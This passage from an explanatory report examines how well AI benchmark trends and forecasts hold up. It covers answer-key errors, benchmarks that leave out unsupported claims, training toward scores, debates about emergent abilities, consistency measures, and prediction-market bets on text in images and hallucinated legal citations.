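But the 3% figure is an estimate. If the real share is 2%, the true accuracy is 97.0%, and if it is 4%, 99.1%, so the model's error rate could be 3% or less than 1%. At the pace in the previous section's invented example, this uncertainty alone moves the forecast date by eight months. Without a correction, the trend would flatten just below 97%, and a forecaster might conclude that progress had stopped. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, since a model can reach it only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

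Errors in the answer key can also distort measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all the airline tasks in *τ-bench* with results on the roughly half that had no known errors. On that half, accuracy was higher and the models' stated confidence matched their results better. A model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The models' consistency across repeated attempts did not reliably improve.

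Other wrong labels make models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues checked 300 older case descriptions against Westlaw. The original labels marked 115 as free of hallucinations, but only 42 were, so at least 73 of the 300 labels (24%) were wrong.

### What the benchmark leaves out

An accurate forecast of a benchmark can still be useless if the benchmark leaves out errors that matter to the person using the forecast. The Princeton series leaves out real cases that fail to support the argument they are cited for. A lawyer with an accurate projection of it still wouldn't know whether AI systems will avoid that error, which is the harder part of the problem.

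Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately for questions about scientific research. In one of their examples, a model claims that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the real paper that introduced it. But according to that paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
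|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the two models had almost the same rate of wrong references, but GPT-5.2 made unsupported claims far more often. Someone who tracked only references would have considered the models equally good. Part of the gap arose because the models couldn't open many papers in PDF form, which a better search tool might fix quickly. The judge also agreed with people on only 88% of its decisions about whether claims were supported. Neither problem is large enough to make the rate of wrong references a substitute for the rate of unsupported claims.

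### Training toward the score

Once a benchmark becomes prominent, developers have a reason to train for it. If they do, scores may rise faster than the ability users care about. A forecaster who measured the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real requests only once, and assumes it stays the same, will then be too optimistic.

A second experiment by Ovcharov shows how a high score can reveal little about a model's ability. He corrupted some citations from Ukrainian court decisions and trained a small model to prefer a text with the correct citation to one with the corrupted version. The model chose correctly 99.7% of the time. But both texts followed a fixed template, and one kind of corruption used article numbers above 9,000, which no Ukrainian code contains. The model could do well by detecting unusually high numbers, and Ovcharov warns against treating the result as evidence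 of legal knowledge. Rewarding image generators with OCR scores carries a similar risk.

Developers of leading models rarely describe their training in detail, so it is harder to catch them doing this. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules, but are barely more consistent. They suspect that developers are deliberately training for the two qualities that improved, but can't confirm it. Some image generators with similar scores on LongText-Bench have very different scores on the much longer passages in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*. Training for the public test would explain that pattern, but so would the greater difficulty of long passages.

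### New methods, and jumps that may not be real

The MOSS-Image results also include a real jump. The best openly released generator before MOSS-Image averaged 64.9% on the longer passages, and MOSS-Image averaged 96.3%. This is a rise of 2.6 in log-odds, or about a year and a half of progress at the pace in the earlier example, and it came in a single release. The developers trained a new model on about 3 billion pictures. The captions preserved the line breaks in the text, and some also recorded where each piece of text appeared. The developers kept blurry and watermarked pictures in the training set and described those flaws in the captions. The report doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice.

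A forecaster could hardly have predicted the date of this jump from open models alone. But GPT Image 2, a commercial model, scores 99.0% on the same test, so a forecaster who also followed commercial models would have known that the jump was possible.

Other jumps come from how tasks are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a dispute about this. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve abruptly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring.

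Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a sign has 20 characters and a generator's accuracy per character rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%. If errors are independent, the share of perfect signs rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect. The probability a model assigns to the right answer may rise slowly for years, but its score on the question changes from zero to one only when that answer becomes the most probable.

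Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They followed models during training and compared ability with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, they measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right, the jump should have disappeared under the last two measures.

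Du and colleagues used this to redefine emergence, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though results from small models are weak evidence about large ones.

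A real threshold is a bigger problem for forecasters than a scoring artifact, which hides progress that a better measure reveals. With a real threshold, there is no upward trend to extend until the model has passed it, so a forecast made by extending earlier results would imply that the ability will never arrive.

Such thresholds seem to be uncommon in broad averages. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, after examining 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 on six harder ones. An average over thousands of questions can still hide a jump in one kind of question, so the finding supports extrapolating the average more than extrapolating performance on a narrow task. Ruan and colleagues' successful predictions are better evidence that performance on individual tasks can be extrapolated,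 though they relied on models' other abilities and not on size or date alone.

### Does reliability rise with average accuracy?

Even if the average follows its trend, a user who needs every attempt to succeed still has to know whether consistency improves too. The small gains in overall reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found varied by benchmark, from moderate on *τ-bench* to almost none on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

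Part of this result follows from the definition of consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)². A model that succeeds half the time scores zero, while models that succeed 10% and 90% of the time both score 0.64. A model could therefore improve from 10% to 90% and end up with the same score. That is reasonable if consistency means predictable behavior, but someone waiting for a system that always works needs to know the share of tasks it completes every time.

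By that measure, recent results are more encouraging. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on 90 cases in which they had to identify the failed component of an online service. Two OpenAI models, the weaker GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, tried each case three times with each of two sets of tools. Sol's share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's. But Sol solved just 7% to 8% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna. Sol solved roughly 80% of cases all three times, and Luna about half.

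In that experiment, most of the gain in average accuracy was a gain in reliability. The two models differ in strength as well as version, so the result doesn't show how quickly reliability improves over time. With one set of tools, Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three passes, so someone who plots a trend from one run per model could mistake variation between runs for a generation of progress.

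*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated identical requests to models that use software tools, and also found that consistency and success go together. When models chose the same tools in the same order on every repeat, they were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when they did not. Differences in the details they gave the tools had no clear effect. The correlation may arise simply because easy tasks produce both consistent behavior and right answers.

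On some tasks, AI systems rarely get everything right on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 systems three attempts at multi-stage data analyses. On one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 never got every decision right on all three attempts, and the best did so on about 11% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash were consistent on different tasks, each doing well where the other's results varied.

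The model with the higher average can even be the less reliable one, as happened with GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra in Li and colleagues' tests. A forecaster interested in reliability therefore needs a separate data series for it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes also counting how many tasks a system has started completing every time and how many it has stopped completing every time, since gains and losses can cancel out in a total.

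Such a series needs care when there are few attempts. If a system succeeds on four of five attempts, cubing 80% suggests a 51% chance of three successes in a row. The unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of three attempts that contain no failure, which is 4 in 10, or 40%. Milletarì and Kundu derive how much this estimate varies by chance, which a forecaster needs to know before fitting a trend line to the series.

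### Is there a better simple rule?

The obvious alternative to a trend line is to predict no change. In the Princeton series, a forecast that GPT-5.1 would match the best GPT-4o model is off by a factor of five, compared with 1,400 for the trend line. But one step earlier, the same rule would have predicted an error rate of about 25% for GPT-4o, which is 20 times too high.

Two other series from earlier sections allow the same comparison: the share of legal research questions that OpenAI's models pass in Vals AI's test, and OpenAI's ratings for text in images on *UltraText Bench*. For these two, the trend assumes that the next release changes the log-odds by as much as the last one did. The "half the trend" column assumes half that change.

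| Forecast | Trend | No change | Half the trend | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citations, GPT-5.1 | 0.005% | 1.23% | 0.08% | 6.57% |
| Legal questions passed, GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 48% | 52% | 39% |
| Text rating, GPT Image 2 | 76 | 58 | 68 | 99.4 |

The no-change forecast is closest in the first two rows. The trend forecast is closest in the third, but it is still much too low. Forecasting half the trend is never the worst option, but only because it always falls between the other two forecasts. Three series are too few to establish which rule is best, and each has only two scores to extrapolate from.

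Extrapolation is more justified when a series covers many models and tasks. Ho and colleagues' projection of general capability turned out slightly low, but a forecast of no change would have been lower still. Forecasting no progress has worked poorly for AI as a whole, even if it may have merit for one company's free chatbot.

Forecasters could also have spotted warning signs for many of the failures. The Princeton line was drawn through two points from different model families, and Ovcharov's two results used different databases. In such cases it makes sense to calculate both the trend and the forecast of no change, and to make the interval cover at least the range between them. For GPT-5.1, that interval would have run from 0.005% to 1.23%, which was still too narrow because neither forecast allows for a new model that is worse than the old one.

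## How did forecasts about text in images and court citations turn out?

Several people have bet on these two tasks without fitting a curve. Many used Manifold, a website where anyone can pose a question about the future and others bet play money on the answer. A price of 39% means that traders collectively consider a "yes" 39% likely. The person who posed the question usually judges the outcome.

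### A neon sign and a release date

In early 2023 the image generator Midjourney could hardly write text. Manifold's market *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) would resolve yes if at least 10 of 20 pictures spelled "Pizza" correctly. Its creator promised to run one prompt five times on December 1, producing four pictures each time. The prompt described an overgrown concrete building with a neon sign saying "Pizza". When the market opened on March 16, 1 of 20 pictures spelled the word correctly.

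A later retest again gave 1 of 20. After OpenAI released DALL-E 3 that autumn, one trade moved the price from 39% to 36%. The market resolved NO on December 2. Later that month, Midjourney released a test version of V6, its first model that could write legible text, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney V6 is Here With In-image Text and Completely Overhauled Prompting*. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said V6 had taken nine months to develop, so work began around when the market opened.

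The NO resolution is weak evidence of what image generators could do. Two rivals, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, could already write legible text, and one trader found that DALL-E 3 handled the exact pizza prompt well. Another trader reported that Holz had told users that text already worked internally and that his team was still deciding whether to include it in the next version. The market's creator, who had based the deadline on a rough guess at development time, said Holz liked text but didn't consider it a priority. Traders therefore had to predict one company's schedule, and a deadline a month later might have reversed the result.

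### What 20 pictures can show

A generator that spells the word correctly 40% of the time would pass a 20-picture test requiring 50% about 24% of the time by luck. This is the chance of 10 or more successes in 20 independent attempts, the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(20−*k*) for *k* from 10 to 20, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 20.

| True success rate | Passes 10 of 20 | Passes 20 of 40 | Passes 10 of 20 at least once in ten tests |
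|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.6% | 39% |
| 40% | 24% | 13% | 94% |
| 50% | 59% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 87% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The last column matters because the Midjourney rules allowed up to one early test a day. A single pass could settle the market as YES, while a failed early test left it open. Someone who kept testing a generator that spelled the word correctly 40% of the time would almost certainly have declared that it could do so at least half the time.

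Luck was not the problem here. Two tests with 1 success in 20 each are consistent with a true success rate between about 0.6% and 17%, and even at 17% a generator would pass less than once in 1,000 tests. Twenty pictures are enough to identify a very bad generator, but not to distinguish one slightly below the threshold from one slightly above it.

### Ten exact words

Manifold's *Will DALL-E 4 be able to generate an image with 10 English words* has much stricter terms. The market's creator will copy the first ten words of ten *New York Times* articles and ask for a person holding a sign with each text. The generator will make four pictures per text, and at least 20 of the 40 must have exactly the right words. A picture fails if it lacks a comma or dollar sign or has an extra word. If the generator refuses a text, the creator will choose another article.

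Both markets require half the pictures to be right. If errors are independent, that takes a per-word accuracy of 50% for one word and about 93% (0.5^(1/10)) for ten. A generator that spelled 60% of single words correctly would usually pass the pizza test but get fewer than one ten-word sign in 100 right.

The 40 pictures also come from only ten texts. If a generator gets "$69 billion" wrong in one picture, it may get it wrong in all four. In the extreme case, where a generator gets each text right in all four pictures or in none, one with a 40% success rate would pass about 37% of the time, compared with 13% if every picture were independent. Using 40 different texts would avoid this problem without requiring more pictures.

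Traders put the chance of a yes at 61% in September 2024, and the question can stay open until October 2028. OpenAI's next major image generator became available in March 2025 as part of GPT-4o, not under the name DALL-E 4. Under the rules, a successor with a different name counts, but a failure by an intermediate version doesn't settle the question. GPT-4o's result is therefore decisive if it is the successor, but if it is an intermediate version that failed, a later model could still lead to a yes.

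The choice of model could affect the result. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got about 3% of characters wrong on 300-character passages. If errors at that rate were spread evenly, only 16% of 60-character signs would be perfect, though the real share was probably higher. GPT Image 2 gets 99.8% of words right on short English pages. At that rate, about 98% of ten-word signs would be correct, so it would almost certainly pass.

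As with Midjourney, the ability existed before users could get it in a product. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o generating an image of a long handwritten poem in a diary while its users still had DALL-E 3, which got the poem only partly right and repeated lines.

### Five prompts and three judges

The 2022 bet on whether AI could draw pictures from complicated descriptions is a close comparison because every detail had to be right, although it involved no lettering. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, staked $100 against a commenter called Vitor, with a deadline of June 2025. Alexander would win if the best of ten pictures was perfect for three of the five prompts. One prompt called for a raven perched on a woman's shoulder with a key in its beak, all in the style of stained glass. Vitor had called the problem "AI-complete",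 meaning roughly as hard as building a human-level AI.

| Date | Best generator | Prompts solved | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

People argued at length about the second row. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander counted three of Imagen's prompts as solved. Commenters objected, and the data-labeling company Surge AI offered to have its staff judge the same pictures. The staff accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue.

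Prediction market users then gave a 62% chance that Surge AI would award him the win for 2023. Edwin Chen (2024), the company's founder, reported the counts behind its decision in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 made ten pictures for each of five prompts. Nine were right for the cat, two for a farmer holding the basketball in a cathedral, and none for the other three prompts. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures were right.

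By these counts, DALL-E 3 solved two prompts under the bet's best-of-ten rule. It would have solved one if at least half the pictures had to be right, and none if all ten did. Under the best-of-ten rule, the verdict also depended a good deal on luck, and a second batch of pictures could have changed it. A generator that draws the farmer correctly 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts, and zero successes in ten is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

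A more lenient judge could also have changed the result. The fourth prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and two pictures came close. Chen showed them to people who hadn't seen the prompt. One viewer saw a fox in red lipstick floating in front of the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. In the other picture the astronaut held the fox, but viewers saw a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been. Chen ruled that both failed. If he had accepted either one, DALL-E 3 would have solved three prompts and the traders' 62% forecast would have favored the actual outcome.

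The color of the basketball was still a problem in 2025. Gwern accepted GPT-4o's ball as red partly because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That ruling didn't affect the outcome, since GPT-4o needed to get only three prompts right and got the other four right.

Alexander won the bet, but his first forecast was much too early. In 2022 he wrote that he expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". By his own count, it took two and a half years before any generator met the terms, which was still within the bet's three-year deadline. Vitor's forecast was further off, since generators met the terms without anything like the breakthrough he thought they needed.

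### Will models stop making things up?

Most dated forecasts relevant to court citations are about hallucination in general. In *AI gets accurate*, Gordon Crovitz predicted that AI models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024, and he mentioned lawyers' invented citations among the problems. He gave no probability. His main argument was that AI companies earn money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. He also pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot did better on news after it gained access to NewsGuard's ratings of news sources. Crovitz helps run NewsGuard, so he had an interest in that remedy.

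His forecast about court citations initially held up well. The false citation rate of the free ChatGPT models in the Princeton experiment fell steeply between January and August 2024, though it later rose again. The specialist legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested that spring were still far from free of hallucinations. By mid-2026, more than 1,700 legal cases had involved hallucinated material, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. That count can rise while models improve, so it doesn't refute his forecast. The larger problem is his wording, since almost any decline would satisfy "begin to stop".

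In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. According to Marcus, whose reply Crovitz quotes, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. GPT-5.1's false citation rate of 6.57% would meet that standard. But at a 20% error rate, only about 9% of documents with 11 citations, the average in the Princeton experiment, would have no false citations.

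Manifold users bet on a vaguer version of the question. In an August 2023 article (Fortune, 2023), the linguist Emily Bender called hallucination unfixable, while an executive at the AI writing company Jasper expected large companies to fix it because they had to. The article prompted a Manifold market about large language models (LLMs), *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* An early trade moved the probability from 33% to 31%. It had fallen to 14% by February 2025 and 5% by June, and was 8% that November, when the market had 708 traders.

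The market's creator, who would judge the result, allowed a language model combined with other tools to count. He gave two standards for "fixed" that could conflict. He would answer no if he could copy someone's prompt and get a hallucination himself, but yes if OpenAI announced a model that hallucinated 99% less often. He also suggested accepting a reputable report of a 95% reduction. If GPT-4 hallucinated in 20% of its answers and a new model did so in 0.2%, that would be a 99% reduction, but anyone who tried 1,000 prompts would still find about two hallucinations.

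By the first standard, the answer at the end of 2025 was clearly no, since GPT-5.1 still invented cases in response to ordinary requests for legal help. The second standard is harder to apply, because nobody had specified which questions to use or which version of GPT-4 to compare with.

Manifold prices from May 2025 show how much the odds depended on the wording.

| Question | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
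| Hallucinations "fixed" by the end of 2025 | 5% |
| Hallucinations "largely eliminated" by 2025 | 10% |
| A score above 90% on SimpleQA before 2026 | 60% |
| Hallucinations "fixed" by the end of 2028 | 50% |

Traders thought a high score on short factual questions was twelve times as likely as the problem being "fixed" over nearly the same period. The SimpleQA question also depends largely on whether a system can search the web. GPT-5 scored above 90% with web search, but answering from memory is much harder.

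Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* fell from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026, even though its creator made a ruling in May 2025 that should have made a yes more likely. He said he would judge the whole product, including any web search and citations. Traders may have lost faith in the technology or come to expect a strict judge, but it's unclear from the price which.

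Putting a number in the question removes some of this uncertainty. Metaculus is a forecasting site whose users state probabilities instead of trading. Its question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), which used GPT-4 at its release as the baseline, had a deadline of June 30, 2025, and resolved No. The community's last forecast gave yes only a 10% chance. Metaculus also scores the forecast over a question's whole life, with a constant 50% earning zero, and the score for this question was −85.7. A constant forecast of about 72% for yes would have earned the same score, so the 65 forecasters must have leaned toward yes for much of the two years.

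A forecast of a fivefold reduction in errors needs to specify the task, because errors can fall much more on one task than on others. On court citations, the best GPT-4o version made about a twentieth as many errors as GPT-3.5, although the Metaculus question starts from a different model.

### Briefs without hallucinated cases

The forecast closest to the lawyer's problem is part of a larger bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The fifth task is to "write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". Others include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so either side could win the bet whether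 or not AI systems can write such briefs.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. As an ordinary wager, this would favor Brundage only if his chance of winning were above 20/22, or 91%. However, both have promised to donate their amounts whatever the result, so only the choice of charity is at stake. In January 2025, 54 other forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus 83%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

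The terms avoid one of the problems in the Midjourney market. A task counts if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a company's decision not to sell a legal product would not count against Brundage. A panel that both men accept will judge the outcome, with broad discretion and months to decide if necessary.

But the wording doesn't specify how many briefs a system must write. Suppose each brief has 20 citations and errors are independent. At GPT-5.1's error rate in the Princeton experiment, about 26% of briefs would have no false citation. If one clean brief in ten attempts is enough, GPT-5.1 had a 95% chance of meeting that half of the item in 2025. If all ten must be clean, its chance was less than one in 700,000. The first reading is more tempting because the $1 million budget would pay for many drafts.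 The terms also don't specify whether the ten weeks of human work may include checking citations.

Published assessments of the ten tasks have so far favored Gary Marcus, who forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that forecast correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus wrote on September 3, 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. However, he is a party to the bet and made the remark in passing on the day GPT-6 Astra's results appeared. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Neither writer describes a test of legal briefs.

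AI may also be improving at different speeds on the item's two halves, writing persuasively and avoiding invented cases. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Myron Moskovitz (2026) finds that AI can write well-researched and logically organized appeal briefs, but that experienced lawyers are still better at strategy and persuasion. Moskovitz runs a team that handles appeals, so he knows the subject but has a stake in the answer. Avoiding invented cases looks easier. GPT-5 caught every non-existent case in the Princeton team's test of automatic checkers, and a system with the bet's budget could check each citation many times before submitting a brief. Success may therefore depend on what the panel considers "persuasive".

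### The legal-brief item as a testable question

Marcus and Brundage tightened their item on converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check in this way. In a footnote, they propose using 20 papers from different areas and require success on all 20. This is much clearer, although 20 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

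The legal item needs more briefs, and it needs to separate false citations from persuasion. One possible wording for the first half follows.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | One AI system open to the public by December 31, 2027, in the same version throughout |
| Briefs | One opening brief for each of 100 appeals, drawn at random from those filed in US federal appeals courts in January 2028 |
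| Tools | Web search, legal databases and automatic checkers, with no human help, for up to 24 hours and $500 per brief |
| Attempts | Only the first brief for each appeal counts, and a refusal is a failure |
| Length | A brief that cites fewer than 20 different cases is a failure |
| Errors | A brief fails if any cited case doesn't exist, or if any name and reference belong to different cases |
| Judges | Two law librarians separately look up every citation in Westlaw and, if it is missing there, in court records; a third settles disagreements |
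| Threshold | Yes if at least 96 of the 100 briefs pass |
| Timing | One test in February 2028, with no repeats; if nobody runs it, the question is void |

Using appeals filed after the system's release keeps it from copying briefs it saw in training. Using one brief per appeal limits the clustering that weakens the DALL-E 4 test. The test requires a minimum of 20 cases because a system can always make fewer errors by saying less, as one trader in the hallucination market pointed out. If the only obstacle is that nobody is willing to do the work, a void result is fairer than a no.

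The threshold of 96 makes it unlikely that luck decides the result, except for systems close to the line.

| True share of briefs without a false citation | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

For 98% of briefs with 20 citations to contain no false ones, a system can get no more than about one citation in 1,000 wrong. At their error rates in the Princeton experiment, GPT-5.1 and even the best GPT-4o version would have almost no chance of passing. The test would also be manageable, taking about 130 hours of work in total if two librarians each spent two minutes on each of 2,000 citations. They could run the same check on briefs that human lawyers file in those appeals to see how often people fail it.

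Misrepresented cases need a separate question, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a decision supports an argument. Three appellate lawyers could each read five randomly chosen citations from every brief and decide by majority whether each cited decision supports the argument. The question would resolve yes if at least 495 of the 500 did. To judge persuasiveness, the same lawyers could compare each AI brief with the one the human lawyer filed, without knowing which is which. If the AI had to win at least 50 of 100 comparisons, a system with only a 45% chance of winning each one would still pass about 18% of the time.

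## How accurate are short-range forecasts of AI abilities in general?

Since 2021, forecasts of AI abilities a year or so ahead have more often been too low than too high, with the largest misses in mathematics. But several hundred forecasters came close on most of the benchmarks they predicted for 2025, and progress was slower than in at least one prominent scenario. These forecasts cover many more questions than the bets on lettering and legal briefs, but very few of those questions concern reliability.

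### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. For a quantity such as a test score, a forecaster can give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the result. Good coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because the range from 0% to 100% contains every possible score.

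Coverage can be too low because the intervals are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the forecasts are right on average, an 80% interval has to extend 13 points each way, and one that extends only 8 points contains 58% of outcomes. If the forecasts are 10 points too low on average, even the 13-point interval contains only 61%. Coverage is almost the same in both cases, so a forecaster also has to check whether the misses fall mostly on one side.

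Sometimes overconfidence is visible before anyone knows the result. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website to give 90% intervals for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of the other contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer lay within more than half of the intervals, so at least half the respondents will be wrong, rather than the one in ten expected with 90% intervals.

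For example, if five people answer 20–40%, 30–50%, 45–60%, 65–80% and 75–90%, no number lies in more than two of the ranges, so at least three people must be wrong. Carlini found the same overconfidence on all his questions. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others were sure that AI would do worse than the average programming contestant, which Carlini thinks was probably already false when they answered. We can't tell from his exercise whether people expected too much or too little, because he had no outcomes to compare with their answers.

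### Large misses in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30, 2022. Forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog, describes how far their forecasts were too low on the first two benchmarks below. A positive number in the last column means the forecast was too low.

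| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (high school contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.4 |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.1 |
| Recognizing pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.2 |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The last benchmark comes closest of the four to testing reliability, and it is the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast.

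The forecast for the best MATH score by June 30 was 12.7%. Google's model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on that day, so the forecast was far too low, but it would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. An accurate forecast would have needed a wide interval, with a substantial chance of almost no change and a substantial chance of a large jump.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year and did much better. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

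A larger group of 169 people made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

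| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

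Across the 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. On the benchmarks, it would have been even further off than the forecasters were.

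Earlier forecasts had not been consistently too low. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a review of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. Planned Obsolescence reports that experts in a 2016 survey overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the 352 experts' 90% intervals. The experts had been too confident that AI would achieve it.

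### A much better year

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
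| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine learning research on a scale where an expert's solution scores 1. The forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered after, so the errors largely canceled out. Both groups were still much closer than Steinhardt's forecasters had been on MATH.

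The o3 announcement also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The forecasters expected the log-odds to rise from there by about twice as much as they did. Some argued that developers trained specifically for this benchmark, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments reasonable and can't fully explain the shortfall. Errors in the questions probably didn't cap the score at 81%, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

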